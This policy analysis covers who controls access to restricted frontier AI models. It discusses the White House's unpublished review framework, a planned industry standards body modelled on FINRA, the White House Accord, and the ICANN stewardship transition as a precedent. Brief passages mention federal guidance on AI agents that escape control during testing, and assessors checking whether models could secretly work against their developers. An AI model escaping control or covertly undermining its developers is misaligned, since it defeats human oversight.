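The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). Much of what outsiders know comes from people officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the government's review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Axios could not establish which trusted partners would get early access, or whether foreign governments could qualify.

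The companies that took part had commented on a draft, but attendees at the August meeting where officials presented the final version could not scan or photograph it. A month later, on 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the companies were essentially relying on memory and that basic questions remained, including who would have access to the models. Companies outside the meetings knew even less. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported critics' concern that secrecy gives some developers a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published.

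By September, companies were competing to join the White House's list of trusted partners without knowing its rules. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America. A rejected company could not tell whether it had failed a security check, applied to the wrong office or never been considered.

The administration also reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Such a request would fit the sequence in the June text, which puts the US government ahead of "other trusted partners" but does not mention foreign testers. The delay could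 leave the UK institute less time to find weaknesses before a release.

The main questions were still open in the autumn. On 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework remained unpublished and that outsiders did not know whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. On 16 October, three federal agencies issued guidance on AI agents that escape control during training and testing (National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). In December, officials and developers set milestones for auditors and internal controls under the voluntary White House Accord (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

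Some foreign defenders did get access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists a NATO agency, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of the company's cyber models. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak. OpenAI does not say whether US officials approved these users or could have refused them.

### The government's role against the yardstick

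The government took over part of three of the nine decision rights. The NSA director sets a threshold for government review, though developers keep their own thresholds. Officials help decide which users to admit, at least for some models. The Commerce Department showed in June that it can in effect suspend a model. Developers still set prices and most conditions of use.

The table lists what the public can verify. The unpublished framework may contain further protections, but applicants cannot rely on rules they are not allowed to see.

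| Feature | The government's part in access decisions |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | None for covering a model or choosing a trusted partner |
| Reasons for decisions | No specific reason in the June letter; no published duty to explain a refusal |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | None published for access decisions |
| Seats with votes for those affected | None; selected companies commented on a draft |
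| Appeal to someone else | None published; the June order creates no right enforceable in court |
| Funding that nobody can withdraw at will | Public money, beyond the companies' control but dependent on Congress |
| Outside audit | None published; Congress can question officials |
| Protection against unilateral rule changes | None; Lutnick could change his list at any time |

When governments and companies select partners together, they meet the first condition of Raymond and DeNardis's definition of multi-stakeholder governance, because they are different classes of actor. They do not meet the second, which requires procedural rules that distribute authority. In June one official could overrule the developer, and no known rule gave the developer a share of his power. Nor did any known rule give a share to users, who were already excluded from the decision before the government became involved.

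### The case for state control

A government can claim a public mandate that a company lacks. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can summon officials, as it did in July when it questioned the head of export controls about the June letter. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a transparent process set by statute.

National security agencies also know things that developers don't. They may know that an applicant is a front for a hostile state, or that an adversary is already exploiting the kind of flaw a model can find. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order's approach to long-standing controls on sensors and lasers, which, like AI, have both civilian and military uses. It suggests that early review could expose paths to misuse before release, but also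 notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would create a new target for attackers.

The government's superior knowledge is a reason to trust its decision only if the people who have that knowledge take part. The June directive is weak evidence that the government used this knowledge well. Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)), though Commerce may have consulted intelligence officials informally.

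The NSA has since taken a key role in testing. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were participating. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's own testing centre has become less visible. Officials told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the centre had no permanent head, and the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear it could lead officials to soften or suppress the centre's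 findings.

### The case against

Critics dispute the legal basis for the government's role. The legal publication Just Security argued that mandatory permits would need statutory authority, which the June order does not invoke, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose them without it. Export controls do rest on a statute. The Commerce Department has regularly used is-informed letters for semiconductor exports to China, according to another Just Security analysis. Applying them to the use of an AI model was new. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system that acts only after a model is released.

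The term "licensing" overstates the government's formal power in one respect. The June letter restricted access by foreign nationals, and Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. But few companies could check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users overnight, and the threat of another such letter gives officials leverage over developers who have broken no rule.

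Secrecy makes that leverage easier to abuse. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it issued the June letter, so suspicion of its motives was predictable. But it also held back OpenAI's model, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation. Outsiders could test such suspicions if the government published its criteria for access.

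Foreign users have the weakest position. They cannot vote in American elections, so the public mandate behind the government's authority at home does not extend to them, and in June their nationality alone was enough to exclude them. The hypothetical Lisbon firm could have passed every check Anthropic made and still lost access, but it could also turn to a supplier outside the United States. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. As more such models appear, an American access list protects people less and puts the defenders it excludes at a greater disadvantage.

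### Five questions from Tech Policy Press

De Mooy (2026) accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that security review before release is reasonable, but she objects to review that depends on officials' discretion. She proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

1. **What makes a model covered?** She would keep the tests secret but publish the kinds of capability that trigger review. Encryption rules worked this way for decades: companies knew which key lengths the government controlled, while its methods of assessment stayed classified. A threshold based only on the computing power used in training would not be enough, because developers can make a model more capable afterwards with little extra computation.
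2. **How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out?** "Up to 30 days" does not settle when the clock starts or who can extend it. De Mooy wants the release to go ahead at the deadline unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.
3. **Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?** She considers the list of roughly 100 approved organisations potentially the most consequential part of the process, and compares it to an industrial policy without accountability.
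4. **What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?** It should receive the evidence and reasoning in writing, with narrow exceptions for secrets, and be able to appeal to a different government authority.
5. **What will the government tell the public, and when?** At a minimum, it should publish yearly figures on the models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, and give prompt notice of any restriction.

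Good answers would fill several gaps in the table, especially on criteria, reasons and appeals, but the government would still make the final decision. De Mooy's proposed appeal is for developers, so a utility or small testing firm left off the list would need a separate right to challenge its exclusion.

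## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body to set safety standards for frontier AI. According to published accounts, it would write standards for testing and reporting, while each developer would continue to choose its own users. A joint body could in principle take over those access decisions.

### What is confirmed and what is not

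The plan grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026 for a US-led body to test the most powerful models before release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Within days, news outlets reported that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop a government-backed version. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that this version's funding, its tests and the SEC's role were unclear.

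On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Information that the talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*).

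Nearly all the further details come from unnamed people who spoke to the same publication for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which appeared on 24 September. They said the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web had not independently verified the report and that nobody had set out the body's enforcement powers.

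OpenAI's confirmation leaves open whether the body would be independent of government, because OpenAI spoke nine days before that report and the proposal it cited included federal supervision. According to Stan, the supervised version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The White House had told the companies to find consensus in the industry before it would get involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Some company representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

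The reported candidates for chief executive were Sriram Krishnan, who had advised President Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Asianet Newsable reports only that the working group had considered them, while ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had contacted both. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were reportedly on a shortlist for chair. None of these accounts says that anyone had accepted a post or how the companies would fill the rest of the board.

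The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's testing centre. Both have relevant expertise but also have ties to OpenAI, which the body would oversee. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI's models. Such ties matter less for an adviser than for a voting board member, provided the body discloses them.

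How the companies would pay for SAFA is also unknown. Hassabis wrote in July that most of the money should come from industry, because testing requires expensive staff and a lot of computing power, but he was describing his own proposal. As of 4 December 2026, there was no credible public report that SAFA had launched, though the reported timetable had not yet run out.

### Whether it would have a say over access

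Asianet Newsable reports that SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, set guidelines for reporting safety incidents, define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should also do its own testing. Some members favoured this because they thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources to test models thoroughly.

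None of these functions includes admitting applicants to a restricted access programme, suspending users, hearing appeals or setting prices. SAFA could still influence the threshold for restriction. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary commitment, so a shared definition of its "Critical" level could change which models OpenAI holds back. Incident guidelines could also affect reporting, for example by requiring developers to disclose misuse by approved users.

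SAFA could also write minimum standards for vetting applicants, but the published accounts do not mention this. Even if SAFA did so, the hypothetical Lisbon firm would still apply to the developer and, if refused, would have no other body to appeal to.

### From the NASD to FINRA

FINRA took about seventy years to reach its present form. The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges form associations that regulated their own members under SEC supervision. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered as one the following year. Brokers did not have to join, but the act let the association bar its members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so firms that stayed out paid the same prices as the general public. Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers in 1983.

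In 1971 the NASD launched Nasdaq, an electronic stock market in which its own members were the dealers. It now both owned the market and policed the firms that made money there. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, which raised costs for investors.

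The SEC censured the NASD in August 1996 after investigating it and finding that it had failed to enforce its rules properly against the dealers, who had too much influence over how it regulated them. The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement, to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry, and to let its professional staff decide whom to investigate.

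It also promised uniform standards for admitting new firms and fair access to its services. Some of the firms that had struggled with the NASD made quick trades through Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, which cost the established dealers money. If an AI access body let established security companies judge applications from their competitors, those companies would have a similar temptation to keep the competitors out.

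The NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary in 1996 and began selling Nasdaq in 2000. It became FINRA in July 2007, when it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. The 1996 reforms depended on outside researchers who could study the dealers' prices and on a government agency that could punish the NASD. Outsiders have no comparable data on AI access decisions, and SAFA as reported would have no supervisor.

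### What a voluntary body would lack

According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, FINRA and its predecessors have relied on people in the industry to write rules, inspect firms and discipline or expel members, with the SEC as a public backstop. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains the safeguards that keep this from being purely private self-regulation. The table compares these safeguards with what is known about SAFA.

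| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Approval of rules | The SEC approves them and can change them | No outside approval |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | Possible chairs named; no balance of seats reported |
| Appeal | To the SEC, then a federal court | None reported |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |

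The three companies could supply some of this themselves by giving outsiders a majority on the board and using FINRA's test of independence, which excludes anyone with a material business relationship with a member firm. They could also sign contracts that let an appeal panel overrule them or let the body fine them. But a company that disliked a ruling could resign when its contract allowed, and a company that never joined would have no obligations to the body. Meta may not join, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat.

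*Beyond Training* (2026) examines this weakness in a study of rules for running AI models rather than training them. The paper rates how well 20 governance mechanisms would work under four scenarios, and industry self-regulation is the weakest. It is the main way to implement only one mechanism, and it blocks three that need a trusted outsider to verify claims. The rating assumes that no independent institution certifies anyone, so SAFA might do somewhat better if its auditors were truly independent. A list of qualifications would not be enough to ensure that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an oversight institution that could also revoke an auditor's credentials and impose fines for serious violations.

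Amodei himself doubts that voluntary rules are enough. In an essay on 30 November he called on Congress to act because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Thomas also thinks that a full AI counterpart to FINRA needs a statute to compel membership, make its rules binding and protect safety coordination from antitrust law.

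Thomas suggests that until Congress passes a law, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that follow its standards. This would work rather like the NASD's early discounts, because developers could stay out but would lose business. It would put less pressure on a developer with few government customers.

Even a body with all of FINRA's powers might not control access. FINRA decides which firms may act as brokers, but not which investors may buy shares. Thomas's design also regulates suppliers and would give customers no new right to use a model. Developers would have to pass safety tests before deploying a model, and the safety officers who signed off on those tests might need a licence.

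FINRA has two functions that are more relevant to refused applicants. It writes rules on how brokers must check and treat their customers, and it runs an arbitration service that customers can require brokers to use in a dispute. An AI body could copy both by setting common vetting standards and creating a panel to hear complaints from applicants rejected by a developer. Thomas does not propose such a panel, and the reports on SAFA do not mention one.

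### Arguments about industry control

Supporters of an industry body point to expertise and speed. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to let a government agency pay. Engineers who know the systems can also write technical rules faster than civil servants. This is a fair argument for letting industry fund and staff the testing of models, but a much weaker one for letting it decide who may use them, because technical knowledge of the model matters less there.

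Critics worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected to Amodei's separate plan for legislation, arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators but companies with many small custom models cannot. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove their guardrails.

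Thomas thinks rivalry would limit collusion because each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company will usually want it enforced. But the Nasdaq dealers were rivals too, and their association did little about wide price gaps because they all gained from them. AI developers might share an interest in easy tests, or in entry requirements that only large companies can afford. Thomas's other safeguards, a majority of independent board members and a government supervisor with its own powers, guard against such collusion better than rivalry.

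### Two bodies the developers have already created

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum supports safety research, publishes guidance on good practice and helps members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, and their representatives govern it. Its members have not given it the power to block a release or decide who may use a model. That may explain why Meta joined the forum but still opposed common standards two years later.

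OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 and contributed to it. The foundation promotes open standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. Its first members included Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Bloomberg and Cloudflare, according to Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards*.

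Anthropic gave the foundation the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside data and software. Before it existed, developers often had to write a separate connection for each source, such as a company's calendar or its files. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed an agent called goose.

The foundation's governing board decides on budgets and new projects. Companies that pay for the highest tier of membership supply most of its directors, as is usual in Linux Foundation projects. Each project's maintainers still make its technical decisions. The protocol's maintainers kept their roles after Anthropic donated it, and its daily development changed little. Users who do not pay for membership can propose changes to the code, which gives them more influence than an applicant to Glasswing has, but not a seat on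 the board.

Anthropic gave up little control over access by transferring the protocol. It had published the protocol as open source in November 2024, so anyone could already use, copy or modify it without permission. Anthropic also stood to gain from the transfer. A protocol becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, and Google and Microsoft have less reason to hesitate over adopting one if a competitor cannot change the terms later.

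Unlike the protocol, a restricted model earns Anthropic money and exposes the company to blame for misuse. If a protocol's maintainers make a bad change, users can keep the old version or write their own, but carelessly approving a user for a restricted model can give an attacker a working exploit before anyone notices. An outside body could approve users, but would still depend on the developer to open their accounts. Anthropic's donation of the protocol shows that it will share control with rivals when openness helps its business, but is little evidence of whether it would let them, or anyone else, choose who uses Mythos.

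### The White House Accord and embedded assessors

While SAFA remained a plan, six companies accepted a looser form of self-regulation. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed what is now known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Alaska Native News' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the safeguards work, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent board committee receive reports on problems and repairs.

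Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, it ran to 308 words, used "should" throughout and set no deadlines or penalties. AI Central also claims that every signatory already had all four layers in place, but the timetable the White House announced on 3 December suggests some work remained. CNA reported that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to aim for the board committee's first compliance review by 31 January 2027.

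Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. The four layers do not address access to restricted models. Under the accord, each company also chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, so an applicant who suspected unfair treatment would have no right to have the auditor consider a complaint. Several states have begun to impose their own legal duties on developers, but as of November the main federal proposals had not become law (Tam, *United States*).

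Embedded assessors can examine a company more closely than ordinary auditors because they work inside it for long periods. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to permanently giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and linked these agreements to its commitments under the accord. Depending on the task, assessors can see unreleased versions of a model, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the staff who built them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

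Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. One will cover the model's alignment and the other will cover how OpenAI monitors it. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's staff, but will also publish findings.

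This access gives outsiders evidence they could not get from a public model, and publishing their findings could embarrass OpenAI into fixing a problem. But according to the published descriptions, the assessors cannot stop a release or decide which users to admit. An assessor with access to admission records could check whether Daybreak favours OpenAI's large customers or rejects small foreign firms more often than others, but none of the four announced assignments covers those records.

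## The transfer of internet naming oversight to a multi-stakeholder community

On 1 October 2016 the US government transferred its oversight of the internet's central lists of names and numbers to an organised community of companies, governments, engineers and users. The transfer is a limited precedent for AI because the government had earned nothing from this oversight, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI would be giving up control of products they sell. But the community gained legal powers over an organisation it does not own, and ten years of records show how it has used them.

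### What the government oversaw

The internet depends on three sets of shared records. The first covers names, through a file called the root zone that lists who runs each domain ending, such as .org or .fr, so that computers can find websites by name. The second covers blocks of the numerical addresses that identify devices. The third covers protocol parameters, codes that software makers must agree on, such as the number that marks a connection as secure web traffic. Engineers call the upkeep of these records the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority.

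The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, is responsible for this work. It also oversees policy for endings such as .com and .org, and has contracts with the registries that run these endings and the registrars that sell names to the public.

From 2000, ICANN performed the IANA functions under contracts with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. The contracts cost the government nothing and left it few decisions to make. When a registry changed its servers, ICANN processed the request, NTIA checked that ICANN had followed the agreed procedure, and the company Verisign updated the root zone. NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) describes the agency's part as "limited and clerical in nature", with no role in numbers or protocol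 parameters.

NTIA also had influence over ICANN because it decided who got the next contract. It opened the 2012 contract to competition. ICANN won, but the risk of losing gave it a reason to keep the agency and internet users satisfied. Any transfer of oversight would have to replace that pressure.

### The announcement of March 2014

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand its role to "the global multistakeholder community" and asked ICANN to convene people to plan the replacement. The US government had described its role as temporary since 1998. NTIA required the plan to have broad community support and meet four conditions: strengthen multi-stakeholder governance, keep the naming system secure and stable, meet the needs of those who relied on the IANA functions, and keep the internet open.

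NTIA said it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation. This ruled out the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) reports that the union's head welcomed the announcement anyway. It also quotes Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar, who warned that ICANN would want autonomy, as all organisations do, and that the community would need "countervailing forces" to keep it in check. ICANN (2014) collected statements from members of Congress, one of which called for "close oversight" of the change.

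### Three proposals and a second negotiation

A coordination group of 30 people, chosen by 13 communities, formed in July 2014. It asked the three communities that used the IANA functions most directly to write the plan, each proposing arrangements for its own part, and then checked that the proposals fitted together.

Two of the three proposals were fairly easy because the communities behind them already had working arrangements with ICANN. The five regional registries that distribute internet addresses proposed to hire ICANN under a service contract and review its performance. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers that writes internet standards, was satisfied with its existing agreement and proposed to keep it. Both communities could take their work elsewhere if ICANN performed badly.

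Oversight of names was harder to transfer because ICANN both oversaw naming policy and maintained the root zone, so once NTIA left, nobody outside ICANN would hold the contract. A working group of 152 members and participants first proposed replacing NTIA with a new independent company, "Contract Co.", but public comments showed that this would not win a consensus. According to the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group's *Proposal to Transition the Stewardship of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA)* (2015), the working group then considered seven models. It dropped two based on trusts because countries outside the United States might not legally recognise trusts. It finally chose to move the IANA staff into a separate subsidiary of ICANN that would work for ICANN under contract.

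A contract between a parent and its subsidiary is a weak check unless someone else can control the parent. The working group therefore made its proposal conditional on reforms to ICANN. The community would need an appeal mechanism and the power to veto the budget, remove the board and approve changes to the most important bylaws. A second group, drawn from ICANN's policy and advisory bodies, negotiated these reforms at the same time.

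NTIA would not give up its oversight role without broad community support, so ICANN could not become independent until the names community was satisfied. This gave the community leverage that it has not had since. The coordination group had expected the accountability work to finish by October 2015, but the negotiation took longer, and ICANN did not submit the complete plan until 10 March 2016.

In June 2016 NTIA found that the plan met its conditions. By its count, participants had spent more than 26,000 working hours on the plan (about 13 years of full-time work for one person), exchanged more than 33,000 messages and held more than 600 meetings and calls.

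Scepticism in Congress was then the most likely remaining obstacle, according to Mondaq's *US telecom agency stewardship transition plan for Internet Assigned Numbers Authority meets*. Senator Ted Cruz led the opposition, arguing that the transfer would let authoritarian governments gain influence over the internet. Congress did not block the transfer. In late September, Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued to stop it, and on 30 September a federal judge in Texas refused their request for an emergency order. NTIA could have extended the contract for up to three more years but let it expire that night, two and a half years after the announcement.

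### What the community can do

The community exercises its powers through a legal entity called the Empowered Community. It has five members, known as decisional participants:

- the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which covers endings such as .com and includes registries, registrars, business users and civil society groups
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for the registries of national endings
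- the Address Supporting Organization, for the regional address registries
- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for ordinary internet users
- the Governmental Advisory Committee, which had 110 member governments in 2016.

Each participant has one vote, and the number of votes needed depends on how drastic the step is.

| Power | Participants that must agree |
|---|---|
| Reject a budget | Four |
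| Recall the whole board | Four |
| Reject a board decision about a review of the naming functions | Four |
| Remove one director | Three |
| Start a binding independent review | Three |
| Approve or reject a bylaw change | Three |

A vote passes only if no more than one participant objects, so three to one passes and three to two fails. According to Domain Incite, this rule requires a fairly high degree of consensus while preventing one group from stonewalling the rest. To reject a decision or remove directors, one participant files a petition and finds a second participant to support it. ICANN then holds a public forum where the board and the community try to settle the matter. If they fail, the participants have 21 days to vote.

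The bylaws are either standard or fundamental. The board can change a standard bylaw by a two-thirds vote, and the change stands unless the community organises to reject it. Changing a fundamental bylaw requires a three-quarters vote of the board and the community's approval, so the change fails if the community does nothing.

The new subsidiary, Post-Transition IANA, now performs the naming functions. A committee of its customers monitors its work, and broader reviews take place every few years. If it fails and attempts to fix the problem do not work, the names community can have it replaced, much as NTIA could choose another contractor.

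Complaints about ICANN's board go to the Independent Review Process, in which outside experts decide whether the board has broken the bylaws. The 2016 plan provided for a standing panel independent of ICANN's policy and advisory bodies, and also let the community bring cases.

These powers have legal force because the Empowered Community is ICANN's "sole designator" under California law, so it formally appoints, and can remove, every director except the president. As a last resort, it can go to a California court. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* calls the position powerful but narrow, and notes that in practice other bodies choose the candidates. ICANN's board now has 16 voting members and four non-voting liaisons. According to ICANN (2026), the At-Large community selected one of the voting members who joined in late 2026, and ICANN's nominating committee selected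 another.

Governments can advise the board but cannot veto its decisions. The board needs a 60% vote to reject advice that no government formally opposes, and no other group's advice gets as much deference. In return, when the community tries to reverse a board decision based on advice from the governments' committee, the committee cannot take part in the initial vote. The arrangement counts as multi-stakeholder governance because no class of actor can decide alone.

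### The sale of .org

The first serious public test came three years later. The Public Interest Registry, a non-profit, had run .org since 2003. On 13 November 2019 it announced that its parent, the Internet Society, would sell it to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm. The $1.13 billion sale would make the registry a for-profit company. The registry formally notified ICANN the next day, because its contract required ICANN to approve or refuse a change of control.

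More than 10.5 million domain names ended in .org, and many belonged to charities. Critics complained that Ethos's structure was opaque and that several people behind the deal were, according to one report, former ICANN officials. The deal would also have left the registry with $360 million of debt to service.

The Empowered Community had no direct say in the .org sale. It can approve or block a sale of ICANN's own assets, but the .org registry belonged to the Internet Society. It also could not overrule the board on an individual contract, though it could have threatened to remove directors. It had little practice at using its powers. Since 2016 its only real functions had been to approve board appointments and "rubber-stamp the budget", as Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* put it.

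California's attorney general had authority over ICANN because he supervises the state's charitable organisations. In January 2020 his office requested information about the sale of the .org registry, and ICANN (2020) acknowledged that it was subject to his regulation. On 15 April, just before ICANN's board was due to discuss the sale, Attorney General Xavier Becerra urged the board to reject it (Murphy, 2020, *As ICANN meets to decide .org’s fate, California AG says billion-dollar deal*). In his letter, he cited his legal powers and wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval", according to Gizmodo's *Sale of .Org Registry to Private Equity Vampires*.

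The board had been ready to decide. After the letter, it dropped the item from its agenda and agreed to extend the deadline to 4 May (Domain Name Wire, *ICANN's attorney general problem*, 2020). It refused consent on 30 April.

MyBroadband's *ICANN blocks transfer of .org to for-profit group* reproduces the ICANN board's reasons for refusing. The registry would have changed from a body with a public mission to one that served its owners. The debt raised doubts about how it would protect the people and organisations that used .org. Ethos had offered a "Stewardship Council" to represent them, but the board considered it untested and possibly not independent. Under the resolution in ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* (2020), the registry could still submit a new request if a court in Pennsylvania, where it was incorporated, approved its conversion.

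Ethos Capital said that ICANN's rejection of the .org sale "sets a dangerous precedent" (Murphy, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*, 2020). The Internet Society's president objected that ICANN had taken too long and overstepped its role (CircleID, *ICANN Board Rejects the Proposed Sale of .ORG to Ethos Capital*, 2020). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the rejection as a victory for non-profit users but wanted ICANN to hold an open consultation to choose a new operator.

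The board refused approval under a right in ICANN's contract with the registry, not through the community's formal powers. It did so two weeks after the state attorney general, who has authority over ICANN, told it to in a letter. Nobody outside the board knows how it would have voted without the letter. ICANN says the board also considered more than 30 letters from stakeholders and views from a public forum, so public opposition may have been enough. But the timing suggests that the attorney general's letter at least made approval much riskier.

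His authority came from ICANN's status as a Californian non-profit, not from the 2016 transfer. The names community had chosen not to change that status. The outcome would have been less certain if ICANN had moved to a country where no official had such powers.

### How the community has used its powers since

The Empowered Community has used its power mostly to approve changes to fundamental bylaws. It approved one set of changes in January 2025 (Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2025)). The set it approved in July 2026 spaced out the reviews of the naming functions and let the customers' committee appoint substitutes (Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026)). The 2026 changes met no serious opposition in the public comments or at the forum.

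A dispute over community reviews of ICANN's accountability was a harder test. ICANN had committed to regular reviews in a 2009 agreement with the US government, and it added them to its bylaws as part of the transfer. The fourth review has been overdue since December 2023, according to *ICANN is Broken*, a critical opinion piece on CircleID. On 3 May 2026 the board approved a bylaw amendment that let it keep postponing this review and two others while a community group redesigned the review system.

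ALAC, the users' committee, petitioned to reject the amendment. It calculated in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the next accountability review might produce no recommendations until September 2029, nine years after the previous one. It objected that the board had missed its own deadlines and then changed the rules. Its chair wrote to the other participants that "remaining in breach" might be better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way (ALAC, 2026).

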